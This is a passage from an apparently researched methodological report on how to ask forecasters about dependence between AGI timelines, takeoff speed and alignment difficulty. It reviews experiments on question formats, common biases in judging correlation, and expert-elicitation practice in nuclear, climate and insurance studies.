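Direct calculation works well for dates and durations. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about when AGI arrives has a standard deviation of 6 years. Each year of delay adds 0.2 years to the takeoff they expect, and if they knew the date exactly, their takeoff forecast would still have a standard deviation of 1.5 years. These figures are invented. The date then contributes 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 years to the spread of takeoff durations, and the correlation is

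1.2 / √(1.2² + 1.5²) = 0.62.

The formula always gives a result between −1 and 1, so the zero in the incoherent column was guaranteed and doesn't count in the method's favor. The low number of inconsistent answers is better evidence, because the students could still have said that X made no difference to Y.

The calculation also provides a check on the marginals. It implies a total standard deviation of 1.9 years for takeoff. If the forecaster had originally given 1.5 years, the answers would conflict, because learning the date ought to reduce their uncertainty. Several students gave similarly inconsistent answers about the vehicles. They said they were as uncertain about the average for all vehicles as about the result for a single one, although a single vehicle must be less predictable.

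The adjusted uncertainty format failed mainly because students thought that learning Y would change their estimate of X but wouldn't narrow the range around it. They were nearly right, since in the linear model behind the method, a correlation of 0.5 shrinks the standard deviation by only 13%, and a correlation of 0.3 by 5%. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest year could believe in a correlation of this size and still report no change in the range.

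Revie and colleagues recommend direct calculation when it is natural to think of one quantity as depending on another, and adjusted expectation otherwise. They prefer both to direct correlation. Their own results for adjusted expectation and direct correlation were almost identical, so they base their preference between those two on earlier literature that advises against asking experts for statistics such as correlations.

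The 1997 pilot found no real difference between direct correlation and other formats. Revie and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, since they had no independent way to observe what each student believed. So neither study shows that direct correlation is more accurate, although Werner and colleagues cite both as showing this.

### Probability tables and bets

Asking for conditional probabilities may work better if respondents can see what their answers imply. According to Werner and colleagues, Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) found that people gave incoherent conditional probabilities, and that showing them a table of joint probabilities led to large improvements.

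In the earlier example, a fast takeoff has a probability of 40% and hard alignment 50%. A respondent might give a 75% chance of hard alignment if takeoff is fast, and also a 75% chance of a fast takeoff if alignment is hard. The first answer implies a 30% probability of both, but the second implies 37.5%. In a table, the respondent has to choose one number for that combination, and the marginals determine the rest.

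| | Hard alignment | Not hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Not fast | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Reading across the top row gives a 75% chance of hard alignment if takeoff is fast, and reading down the first column gives a 60% chance of a fast takeoff if alignment is hard. A respondent who disagrees with the 60% can change the 30%, which changes both conditional probabilities. The table guarantees coherent answers even if someone fills it in carelessly, so the improvement in coherence doesn't show that the answers came closer to what people believed.

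Abbas, Budescu and Gu (2010) inferred joint probabilities from graduate students' choices between bets on the height and weight of people at their university, instead of asking for the probabilities directly. The students had a financial incentive to answer honestly and accurately. In the general form that Werner and colleagues give, Bet A pays a fixed prize if X is below its median, whatever the value of Y. Bet B pays the same prize if X is below its 75th percentile and Y is below some value y. The analyst adjusts y until the respondent has no preference between the bets. Bet A has a 50% chance of paying out, so the respondent must also see a 50% chance that X is below its 75th percentile and Y is below y.

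If X and Y are independent, the bets are equally good when y is at the 67th percentile, since 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5. If they always rise together, the bets are equally good when y is at the 50th percentile. A respondent with the 0.57 correlation would settle at about the 56th. The range from independence to a perfect positive link covers only 17 percentile points, so the answer of a respondent who can't distinguish between the 56th and 60th percentiles will be a rather imprecise measure of dependence.

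Abbas and colleagues judged the method reasonable in both difficulty and accuracy. However, building a full joint distribution takes many choices, and offering real prizes for bets on AI would run into the same problems as prediction markets on AGI and extinction. The choices could be hypothetical, but respondents would then lose the incentive to answer carefully.

### Judging dependence among several variables

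Some models of three or more quantities need questions with more than one condition. *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts* (Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm, 2014; first presented in 2013) tested such questions on air pollution. According to Werner and colleagues, 14 experts with statistical training judged how sulphur dioxide emissions and fine particles in the air of Alabama are related. The experts worked in two groups, with two versions of a network. One question format asked for correlations directly, while the other asked for the probability that a variable is above its median given that one other variable is above its own, then given that two others are, and so on.

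The results were mixed. Direct correlation did best on the first version of the network, and the three most accurate experts had all used it. But when the researchers averaged performance for each format and version, conditional probabilities did better. They drew no firm conclusion because differences between the two versions of the network could have affected the results. With only 14 people split into two groups, one or two experts could also have determined the outcome.

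The conditional questions become unwieldy as variables are added. Morales Nápoles gives an aviation example with seven variables in *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence*. For the last question, experts estimate the chance that the seventh variable is above its median if the other six all are. Experts grew more concerned about such questions as the list of conditions got longer. Researchers can instead ask for the ratio of one correlation to another, but Werner and colleagues report that this did neither better nor worse, and that experts often thought about ordinary correlations instead.

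The three AI quantities require only one question with two conditions, which is manageable, but a respondent's earlier answers limit the range of consistent answers to it. Suppose a respondent thinks that if takeoff is faster than their median estimate, there is a 70% chance that alignment is harder than their median estimate and an 80% chance that AI arrives earlier than their median date. Their probability of harder alignment given both fast takeoff and early AI must then be between 62.5% and 87.5%, so an answer of 90% would contradict their earlier answers.

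### For and against asking for a correlation

The main evidence for asking directly comes from the 2000 experiments, where direct correlation was the most accurate and least difficult method. It also requires only one number, which Revie and colleagues think is one reason their students liked it. A long survey could include it with very little extra effort.

The main objection to asking for a correlation directly is that people need to understand what a correlation is. Revie and colleagues suggest that Clemen's students did well because they had just finished a course on the subject. This plausibly explains their accuracy, but the Strathclyde students had studied correlation too, and 12 of their 69 direct answers still contradicted their own view that the relationship was positive and imperfect, so training evidently doesn't prevent such mistakes.

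Reviewers disagree about what the older evidence shows. In a 1982 experiment, Gokhale and Press had people estimate correlations from scatterplots. Clemen and Reilly cite it as showing that people with statistical training can do this reasonably accurately, while Werner and colleagues cite it as showing that even trained statisticians struggle. Either way, estimating a correlation from a plot is a different task from putting a number on a belief without a plot.

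The low variability of direct answers usually means less error when there is a single true value, as with share returns. But AI forecasters may really disagree about whether early AI makes a fast takeoff more likely. If a format leads most people to choose a few familiar values such as 0.5, it will hide the disagreement the survey was meant to find.

Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's answers across question formats can improve accuracy. But Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that adding people generally helps much more than adding formats, so a survey shouldn't add so many formats that respondents drop out.

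### How far the results apply to AI

No one appears to have repeated the six-format comparison since Werner and colleagues published their review in 2017. This isn't very surprising, because testing such methods is extremely difficult and costly, according to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review of how statisticians turn expert knowledge into probabilities. Realistic tests require experts to do complex, unfamiliar tasks, and experts differ enough that a convincing study needs many of them. The evidence about formats therefore still comes largely from a few small experiments with students.

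The accuracy experiments tested both whether participants knew how two quantities were related and whether they could express that knowledge in a given format. This is probably a more serious problem than the use of students, since many AI forecasters know at least as much statistics as an MBA student and are much more used to stating probabilities. A student who had seen the S&P 500 and the Dow rise and fall together could remember that they are highly correlated, but nobody has seen a series of takeoffs, and there is no true correlation to check the answers against. A survey of joint beliefs needs a format that expresses those beliefs faithfully, and only the Strathclyde study was designed to test whether a format does this.

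Takeoff is a one-time event, which also affects how the formats compare. Clemen and Reilly's warning about such events concerned concordance questions, but it seems to apply to direct correlation as well. A correlation between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty describes a pattern across many imagined futures, while a conditional question, like the quadrant question, requires imagining only one. This difference could reverse the ranking of direct correlation and conditional probability, though no experiment has tested this.

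Conditional questions are therefore the better choice for AI, even though they performed poorly in 2000. Their main weakness was incoherence, and a probability table can correct much of that during the interview. Forecasters on platforms such as Metaculus also have practice with conditional questions, which Clemen's students presumably lacked. Direct calculation is a good alternative for timelines and takeoff, which both have natural units, but it suits alignment difficulty badly because respondents have no unit for stating how much harder the problem becomes. Direct correlation is still worth using as a check with respondents who regularly work with correlations.

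Individual answers will probably be imprecise whichever format a survey uses. Suppose a respondent's true belief corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 between fast takeoff and hard alignment, and their answer is off by 0.25, as a typical student's was in the pilot. The survey could then record anything from 0.05 (practically independent) to 0.55 (fairly strongly linked). In the invented catastrophe example, total risk would be 20.4% with a correlation of 0.05 and 23.1% with 0.55. That error matters little for a rough estimate of total risk, but it could hide whether a respondent accepts the argument for a common cause.

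## Common errors in judging whether two things go together

Averaging many survey answers partly cancels out random mistakes about dependence, but not errors that push most people in the same direction. Psychologists have found several such errors. Their experiments used drawings, test scores, shares and eye colour. None concerned AI, so the implications for AI forecasts are inferences.

### Links that aren't there

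Illusory correlation is seeing a link between unrelated things, or seeing a stronger link than exists. Loren and Jean Chapman demonstrated it in 1967 with the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a human figure and a psychologist looks for signs of the patient's personality. According to the encyclopedia entry *Illusory Correlation* (2021), they first asked clinical psychologists which features of the drawings go with which symptoms. They then showed students drawings paired at random with symptoms. The students reported many of the same links as the clinicians, such as unusual eyes in drawings by suspicious people. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, paired handwriting samples at random with invented personality profiles to study whether the same error helps keep handwriting analysis in use.

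The false links people saw in the Chapmans' studies were ones that sounded plausible in advance. Fast takeoff and hard alignment both sound dangerous, and that alone could make them seem related.

People can also see links between plain numbers. Malmi (1986), in *Intuitive covariation estimation*, showed 142 students 100 pairs of three-digit numbers, described as scores on two aptitude tests, at nearly one pair a second. The students then saw ten new scores on the first test and predicted the matching score on the second. The table shows the correlation that their average predictions implied.

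| Correlation in the pairs | Correlation implied by the predictions |
|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 |
| −0.01 | 0.51 |
| −0.43 | 0.17 |
| −0.61 | 0.19 |
| −1.00 | −0.08 |

The students could tell stronger positive links from weaker ones, but they saw a link where there was none and almost completely missed a perfect negative one. Malmi suspects that the instruction to get an idea of "the relationship" between the tests contributed. Seeing the pairs a second time hardly helped a new group, whose implied correlation for unrelated numbers went from 0.27 to 0.26. People did much better when Malmi replaced the numbers with lines of different lengths.

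A survey about AI should therefore make clear that "no link" is an acceptable answer. Asking about takeoff speed may also be safer than asking about duration, because people who think fast takeoff goes with hard alignment would then be describing a positive link.

People also give too much weight to cases where both things are present. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) describes a 1963 experiment by Jan Smedslund in which medical staff received records of whether patients had a symptom and whether they had a disease. The staff relied mostly on patients with both, although patients with only one or neither are just as informative about the correlation. Someone who has read many stories about a fast takeoff with hard alignment might neglect the other three combinations. Filling in a probability table at least makes them consider all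 four.

To reduce illusory correlation in general, Werner and colleagues recommend training in probability, counterexamples and relevant statistics. Nobody has statistics on AI takeoffs, so a survey would have to rely on probability training and counterexamples.

### Reversing a conditional probability

The chance that a patient with a disease tests positive can be very different from the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease. David Eddy reported in 1982 that doctors confused the two when judging X-rays for breast cancer. Suppose 1% of women have cancer, and the X-ray is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it. A woman with a positive X-ray then has about a 7% chance of cancer. Given similar figures, most doctors said about 75%.

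The same confusion could badly distort answers about extreme takeoffs. Suppose someone gives a very fast takeoff a 10% chance and hard alignment a 50% chance, and thinks alignment is 90% likely to be hard if takeoff is very fast. The chance of a very fast takeoff if alignment is hard is then only 18%.

The best-known remedy is to state the probabilities as frequencies. For example, of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 without cancer. When Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested this in 1995, the share of answers reached by correct reasoning rose from 16% to 46%, still less than half. Werner and colleagues recommend using frequencies where possible, along with diagrams and a discussion of how the quantities are related before anyone gives a number. Frequencies may be less helpful to people forecasting AI, who would have to imagine 100 futures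 instead of counting patients.

### Detailed stories that seem too likely

Adding a detail to a scenario can make it more convincing, but can't make it more probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the probability of events in 1983. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so the less probable scenario seemed more than three times as likely.

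People make the same mistake when they can see both options. Werner and colleagues cite an experiment that asked whether a randomly chosen man is more likely to have had more than one heart attack, or to have had more than one and be over 55. Most people chose the second.

Frequency wording reduces this error. In Tversky and Kahneman's heart attack question, 65% of people made it when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating how many of 100 men fitted each description.

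In a survey about AI, a consistency check would catch only the worst cases of this error. If someone gives fast takeoff a 40% chance and hard alignment a 50% chance, they can't consistently give a 45% chance to both happening. But suppose they consider the two independent, which implies a 20% chance of both, and a vivid story leads them to say 30%. That answer passes the check, and it looks like a belief that alignment is 75% likely to be hard if takeoff is fast.

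### Reasoning from cause to effect

Tversky and Kahneman (1980) asked 165 people whether it is more likely that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two probabilities are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Seventy-five people said they were equal, 69 thought the first was more likely, and only 21 chose the second. Mothers pass eye colour to daughters, so the more common wrong answer was to favour the inference from cause to effect. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth have questioned this interpretation, because some people may have misread the question.

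AI arrives before takeoff finishes, so respondents may find it easier to see early AI as a cause of fast takeoff than to see fast takeoff as evidence of early AI. Asking the median question in both directions would reveal this, because the two answers should be equal.

Werner and colleagues suggest asking experts to consider alternative scenarios and recruiting experts from different backgrounds, but they don't report results for either. The closest tested remedy is Moskowitz and Sarin's joint probability table, which forces the conditional probabilities in the two directions to be consistent.

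### Missing what happens in rare extremes

Someone can correctly judge that two things usually go together and still misjudge whether their extremes do. Ungeheuer and Weber tested this in four experiments, mostly with students (*The Perception of Dependence, Investment Decisions, and Stock Prices*, 2017). Participants saw 100 years of invented returns for two shares, ten of them extreme, divided €10,000 between the shares and answered questions about how the returns moved together. Their pay depended on how their investments performed.

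When the link was the same in ordinary and extreme years, most participants recognised it. With a correlation of 0.6, 98 of 127 said the shares moved together, and with −0.6, 94 said they moved in opposite directions. But participants underestimated the strength of the pattern, judging that shares that moved together 80% of the time did so slightly less than 70% of the time.

In the second experiment, 94 new participants saw two pairs of shares. One pair moved together in the 90 ordinary years and in opposite directions in the 10 extreme years. The other pair did the reverse. Both had a Pearson correlation of zero, but participants thought the first pair tended to move together and the second to move in opposite directions, as if they were counting years and ignoring the size of the returns.

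Only 16 of the 94 participants answered at least three of the four questions about extreme years correctly. Another 18 got at least three backwards, apparently because they assumed that extreme years followed the same pattern as ordinary ones. The other 60 did neither. Participants had spent more time looking at the extreme returns, so they hadn't skipped over them.

Ungeheuer and Weber then made the extreme returns large enough to determine the sign of the correlation, which was −0.21 for the pair that usually moved together and 0.21 for the pair that usually moved apart. A cautious investor should put less money in the second share when the correlation is higher, because it gives less protection against losses. Participants who misunderstood the extremes put in more instead, €4,077 compared with €3,154.

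In the fourth experiment, a simpler display helped people understand the extremes. Of the 62 people who saw only a list of returns, 28 understood them, compared with 15 of the 76 who saw only price charts. But the list group's judgements of the overall link still followed the ordinary years.

This is another reason to ask separately about the fastest takeoffs and hardest alignment problems. People running a survey should also watch for respondents who reuse their answer to one question for the other. Someone who answers 70% to the median question and then repeats it for the fastest and hardest tenths is describing a much stronger link at the extremes than the Gumbel copula, which gives 52%.

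The error could also go the other way for AI. Ungeheuer and Weber note that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read a description of the probabilities, and less weight when they see outcomes one at a time. Forecasters know the worst combination only from descriptions, so they may give it too much weight.

### Drawing outcomes one at a time

In *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer (2019) gave 286 people, mainly students, information about two investments, either as a table of joint probabilities or as 60 random draws. Some saw the draws as numbers and others as bar charts.

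| | Table | Draws as numbers | Draws as bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw that the investments moved together (correlation 0.6) | 21 of 98 | 68 of 96 | 57 of 92 |
| Saw that they moved in opposite directions (correlation −0.6) | 38 of 98 | 52 of 96 | 62 of 92 |

People who saw draws also invested more sensibly, while those who saw the table hardly responded to the correlation. Time spent looking at the information didn't explain the difference. The bar charts also helped ordinary investors in a separate field experiment.

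An analyst could use the same method to check a respondent's joint belief about AI, by showing them simulated futures one at a time. But with a 70% answer to the median question, only about two of 60 futures would combine the fastest tenth of takeoffs with the hardest tenth of alignment problems under the normal copula, and about three under the Gumbel. Hardly anyone would notice that difference. If all 60 futures came from the fastest tenth of takeoffs, the numbers would be about 23 and 31, which are much easier to tell apart.

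### Counting one source several times

People also overlook dependence between their sources of information. In an experiment reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2013), participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. Participants saw computer A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer.

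In one round, the four computers estimated 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. Participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. These average 9.88, which is too high because computer A's estimate of 12 is part of all four numbers. The table shows the median error in several versions of the experiment, where 0 means participants allowed fully for the overlap and 1 means they ignored it.

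| Version | Median error |
|---|---|
| Participants see four independent estimates | 0.05 |
| Participants see A and the intermediaries | 0.68 |
| Same, with three times the reward | 0.65 |
| Same, with a hint to think about what intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Same, with advice to work out the original estimates | 0.00 |

Participants didn't improve over ten rounds either. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people could do the arithmetic but didn't notice the problem, which explains why a hint worked but offering more money didn't. People also made the error when they read newspaper articles about two related forecasts of German economic growth.

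Someone who has read five essays that link fast takeoff to hard alignment may count them as five separate reasons to believe in the link, even if all five took the idea from the same earlier essay. Since the hint was successful, it may help to ask respondents which of their reasons come from the same source before they give a probability.

### Answering to fit an outlook

A respondent who believes that AI will go badly may say that early AI, fast takeoff and hard alignment go together because all three seem like bad news. The clusters of opinions in Field's survey could come from such outlooks.

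The closest experimental evidence is about judgements of personality. In *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, 50 people rated fictional characters on pairs of traits that people commonly assume go together, are unrelated or are opposites. The experimenters controlled how the traits were related among the characters, but participants' assumptions about which traits go together still systematically affected their ratings.

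A reasoned belief in a common cause can produce the same answers as an outlook. Asking people to explain the link is useful but not enough, because a plausible explanation is easy to invent. Stronger evidence would come from questions where the outlook and the argument predict different answers:

- **Links that go against the outlook.** Byrnes, whose common cause is a new paradigm, also thinks earlier AI would be easier to align. Someone who accepts his argument should therefore link early AI with easier alignment, although early AI sounds like bad news.
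- **Events with no plausible connection.** If a respondent also thinks that a fast takeoff makes a large natural earthquake more likely, the outlook is probably driving the answer.
- **Removing the cause.** The survey could ask respondents to suppose that the new paradigm turns out to be impossible. If the paradigm was their only reason for the link, the link should disappear.

It could also ask them to suppose that the cause is present. In the earlier Bayesian network, a discovery was the only link between fast takeoff and hard alignment. Before learning whether the discovery has happened, someone with those beliefs would give hard alignment a 65% chance if takeoff is fast and 40% if it isn't. Once they know it has happened, they should say 80% either way. A respondent who still thinks takeoff speed matters may be answering to fit an outlook, but may also have a second reason for the link,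 so the interviewer should ask for their reasons before deciding which it is.

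## How other fields elicit dependence and combine experts

Nuclear engineers, insurers and climate scientists have asked experts about dependence to inform real decisions, without data to check the answers. Their experience provides a workable interview procedure, but it is less helpful on how to combine answers from experts who disagree, which any survey about AI will also have to do.

### The nuclear accident study

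From 1990 to 2000, a joint US and European programme measured the uncertainty in computer models that predict how radioactive material would spread from a damaged nuclear plant and how much harm it would do. *Uncertainty analysis comes to integrated assessment models for climate change…and conversely* (Cooke, 2012) reports that 69 experts in nine panels answered 2,036 questions, at a cost of about $7 million in 2010 dollars. Each expert received $15,000.

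Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes*, describe the procedure:

1. Project staff picked the inputs that contributed most to the models' uncertainty. They asked only about quantities that someone could in principle measure, not about a model's abstract parameters.
2. They tried out the questions on other specialists and revised them.
3. Selection panels chose experts for their reputation, publications and range of viewpoints.
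4. At a first meeting, the experts practised giving probabilities and discussed every question.
5. Over the next six to ten weeks, each expert prepared a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity, with written reasons.
6. Most panels met again to compare approaches without revealing their numbers. Each expert then had a private session with a probability specialist and a subject specialist, which also covered dependence.

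To assess dependence, experts estimated the probability that one quantity would exceed their median estimate if another exceeded its own. For example, suppose that in people over 40, treatment for high radiation exposure proves more effective than the expert's median estimate. What is the probability that its effectiveness in people under 40 also exceeds the expert's median estimate for that group? Cooke reports that experts "quickly bought into this format". This is mildly encouraging, since conditional questions did badly in the student experiments of 2000, but experts can be comfortable with a question and still answer it inaccurately.

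The analysts turned each answer into a joint distribution by choosing the copula that adds the least information, meaning the one closest to independence that is still consistent with that answer. This choice has a large effect on the extremes. For the respondent who gives a 70% chance of harder-than-median alignment if takeoff is faster than the median, this copula spreads the probability evenly within each quadrant. The chance that alignment is among the hardest tenth of possibilities if takeoff is among the fastest tenth is then 14%, compared with 38% under the normal copula and 52% under the Gumbel.

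The panels were far less certain than the people who built the models. Cooke's supplementary material compares the panels' ranges with earlier in-house estimates from the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe. For the peak concentration of radioactive material 10 km downwind, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th was 3 in the in-house estimate and 174 in the panel's. This is a reason for caution about AI takeoff simulations, whose builders also supply many of the input ranges.

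### Asking for more detail about extremes

Sea-level rise is more like AI risk, because the horizon is long and the worst outcomes require several things to go wrong together. In 2019 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published a structured elicitation on the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets. They modelled correlations between the processes that drive ice loss, including dependence in the tails. For 5°C of warming, the median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 51 cm, and the 95th percentile was 178 cm. Including dependence raised the estimates by roughly 15%, which is small compared with the gap between those two figures.

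*Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018) describes a way to elicit this kind of detail only where it is needed. The interviewer starts with the median question and then divides the part of the distribution that matters most into smaller pieces. Each question has a single condition, and before each one the interviewer calculates which answers would be consistent with the previous ones. The respondent who answered 70% might continue like this:

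1. If takeoff is among the fastest tenth of possibilities, what is the chance that alignment is harder than the median? The respondent says 90%.
2. If alignment is among the hardest tenth, what is the chance that takeoff is faster than the median? The respondent again says 90%.
3. If takeoff is among the fastest tenth, what is the chance that alignment is among the hardest tenth? The interviewer explains that anything from 0 to 90% is consistent, and that 10% would mean no link.

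The interview can stop after any question, and the analyst fills in the rest with the copula closest to independence. Once the respondent has answered the third question, the chance of the combination people fear most no longer depends on that copula. The method can also represent patterns that a single correlation can't, such as a link that exists only at one end of the scale.

The 2018 manuscript applies the method to terrorism insurance. Sixteen experts first estimated the number of attacks in Central Asia and in Western Europe in 2017. One expert who accepted their combined estimates then answered six questions about dependence.

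| Suppose there are more than | Chance of more than | If there is no link | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 attacks in Central Asia | 62 in Western Europe | 50% | 50% |
| 199 in Central Asia | 62 in Western Europe | 50% | 3% |
| 197 in Western Europe | 73 in Central Asia | 50% | 4.5% |
| 199 in Central Asia | 197 in Western Europe | 5% | 2.5% |
| 199 in Central Asia | 225 in Western Europe | 1% | 4% |
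| 225 in Western Europe | 199 in Central Asia | 5% | 1% |

The manuscript interprets these answers as a slight negative link, close to independence, because different kinds of groups are active in the two regions. The numbers don't support this, since an answer of 3% where independence implies 50% is close to the strongest negative link possible. The fifth answer is also impossible given the fourth, because more than 225 attacks can't be more likely than more than 197. The last two questions describe the same combination from opposite directions, but one answer implies a joint probability of 0.2% and the other 0.01%. Some of the figures may be misprints, or joint probabilities recorded as conditional ones. In any case, the method was designed to rule out contradictions, but it evidently still needs software to check every answer during the interview.

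To prepare for these questions, the expert reasoned backwards from a very violent year in Central Asia to the events that might cause it, and then forwards from those events to their effects in Western Europe. An AI forecaster could usefully prepare in the same way, by working backwards from a very fast takeoff to its possible causes and then asking how each cause would affect alignment. This should reveal whether the forecaster has a common cause in mind.

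### Common practice in 53 case studies

In their 2017 review, Werner and colleagues found 53 publications in which analysts had elicited dependence for a real decision or risk analysis. Their percentages appear to be based on 59 entries, probably because some studies used more than one type of question. About 61% of the entries used Bayesian networks, and far fewer used copulas. Environmental and ecological problems accounted for 39%, infrastructure for 24% and energy for 12%.

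Many of the studies leave out information that readers need to judge the results. Of the entries, 37% don't describe how the analysts combined the experts' answers, 22% weighted experts by their performance, and 19% weighted them equally. Guides to ordinary elicitation recommend five to ten experts, but only 15% of the entries had that many. Another 22% had fewer than five, and 34% gave the number only as several.

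The popularity of conditional probabilities in these studies is weak evidence that they work well. Bayesian networks need them as inputs, so an analyst who has chosen a network has little reason to try another format. The review shows that eliciting dependence is practical in many fields, but in most of these studies the analysts had no way to check whether the answers were right.

### Averaging experts can create dependence

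Winkler and Clemen found in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* that adding experts helps more than adding question formats. Each extra expert helps less than the one before, but adding experts still considerably reduces the risk of a very inaccurate average. These results concern averages of stated correlations. Averaging whole joint distributions is more complicated, because disagreement between experts can again look like a link between the variables that none of them believes in.

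Suppose two experts both think that takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are independent, but one is much more worried than the other.

| | Fast takeoff | Hard alignment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Expert B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 34% |

If a fast takeoff and hard alignment were independent in the averaged forecast, the chance of both would be 25%. It is 34% only because the same expert gives the higher probability for both, and this raises the chance of hard alignment given a fast takeoff to 68%. If A instead gave 20% for a fast takeoff and 80% for hard alignment, and B gave the reverse, the two outcomes would be negatively correlated in the average, with a 16% chance of both.

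Geometric pooling, which multiplies the experts' probabilities and rescales them, happens to give 25% in this example. But Werner and colleagues point out that neither method preserves independence in general. They also doubt that independence should always be preserved, since experts may agree on it by accident. If the experts share a reason for it, the analyst can draw a Bayesian network without an arrow between the variables and average the probabilities at each node separately.

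As with survey answers, the 34% suits a lawmaker who thinks A and B are equally likely to be right. A researcher who wants to know whether experts see a link should instead measure the strength of the link in each expert's beliefs and average the results, which gives zero here.

In the terrorism study, the researchers fixed the marginals before asking about dependence, so that a "violent year" meant the same thing to every respondent. An AI survey could do this too, but if it set the median at 2040, someone who expects AGI in 2029 would have to reason as if 2040 were their own median. Questions based on respondents' own medians are easier to answer, but "early" then means different dates to different people.

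Some analysts prefer not to combine experts' judgments. Cooke says that Morgan and Henrion recommended in 1990 that analysts investigate disagreements and, if these persist, present every view. That was impractical in the nuclear study, where each panel's results fed into the next and keeping the experts separate would have required 67 million different simulations. A survey of 50 AI forecasters would produce only 50 joint distributions, so its organisers could easily publish them all alongside any average.

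### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Instead of weighting experts equally, an analyst can give more weight to those who do well on seed questions. In Cooke's Classical Model, the best-known system for doing this, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question. The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each of the four intervals these percentiles create, and calculates how likely counts at least that far from the expected ones would be if the expert's percentiles were accurate. This probability is the expert's calibration score. With 20 seed questions, about two answers should fall outside the 5th to 95th percentile range. If six do, split evenly between the two ends, the score is about 0.1, and if ten do, it is about 0.0001. The expert's weight is proportional to this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and experts below a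 cut-off get no weight.

Few experts score well. Cooke reports that only six of the 40 sets of answers tested in the nuclear study would have passed a conventional 5% test. Performance weighting generally gave more accurate and narrower combined ranges than equal weighting. The organisers still used equal weights in the main analysis, partly so that it would represent different approaches to modelling.

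Researchers still disagree about whether experts differ consistently enough to justify unequal weights. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested whether chance could explain the differences between experts in 49 studies. They randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, compared the results with the real panels, and rejected chance as an explanation. According to Hanea (2018), opponents of unequal weights argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Even if the differences are real, a short set of seed questions may not identify the best experts.

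These scores measure how well people judge single quantities. For dependence, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues proposed a separate score, which compares the expert's correlations with the true ones. With two quantities, a true correlation of a and an expert's answer of b, it is

D = 1 − √(1 − [(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]^(1/4) / √(1 − ((a + b)/2)²)).

A perfect answer scores 1. The table shows the scores for other answers when the true correlation is 0.6.

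| Expert's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 |
| −0.6 | 0.55 |

An answer of 0.9 scores lower than an answer of 0, even though 0.9 is closer to the truth. The score heavily penalizes claiming a nearly perfect correlation, so an expert who wants a high score has reason to be cautious about giving strong correlations.

In the Delft air pollution exercise, experts who were good at judging single quantities were often not good at judging dependence. One expert had by far the best calibration score in their group and would have received all of the group's weight under the Classical Model, but scored only 0.12 and 0.09 for dependence. The expert with the highest dependence score, 0.87, had a calibration score of 0.0006. In a later study of rainfall, Werner and colleagues also found that the best judges of single quantities were not the best judges of dependence.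 Both studies were small, but they suggest that a good record on AI timelines is not enough reason to trust someone's views on dependence.

Weighting experts by their dependence scores appeared to help a great deal in Delft. In one of the four tests, the weighted combination scored 0.95, compared with 0.66 for equal weights. However, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues chose the weights and the cut-off using the same true correlations they then used to score the result. In two of the four tests, the procedure gave all the weight to the expert who had already done best. A fair test would set the weights on one group of questions and score them on another.

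### Which seed questions could exist for AI

Nobody can score forecasts of takeoff or superintelligence in time to weight the forecasters, so seed questions for AI would have to be about something else. Some panels in the nuclear study had a similar problem. The panel on radiation doses inside the body had 55 seed questions, on topics such as how long plutonium stays in various organs, but two other panels had none. The panel on late health effects answered questions about forthcoming results from studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. According to Cooke, the format of those results then changed, and nobody could recover the answers. The same could easily happen to seed questions about AI benchmarks, which developers often abandon once models do well on them.

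Seed questions about single quantities are easy to find. Forecasters could estimate the longest time horizon METR will have measured in a year, or an AI company's revenue next quarter. A seed question about dependence is harder, because one event doesn't reveal a correlation. It needs many comparable cases, and a few sets of them might serve:

- **Timelines and takeoff.** Across many benchmarks, how closely does the time AI took to reach human level correlate with the time it then took to reach a near-perfect score?
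- **Capability and alignment.** Across models released next year, how closely will the length of task a model can complete correlate with how often it breaks its instructions in a standard test?
- **Speed and alignment.** Across successive models from the same company, do larger jumps in capability go with more failures in safety tests?

The analyst would need data that respondents haven't seen, and chance would strongly affect the answers. If 20 models show a correlation of 0.4, the 95% interval for the underlying correlation is roughly −0.05 to 0.72, and it should be wider because many models share methods and training data. Telling good forecasters from lucky ones would therefore take many such questions.

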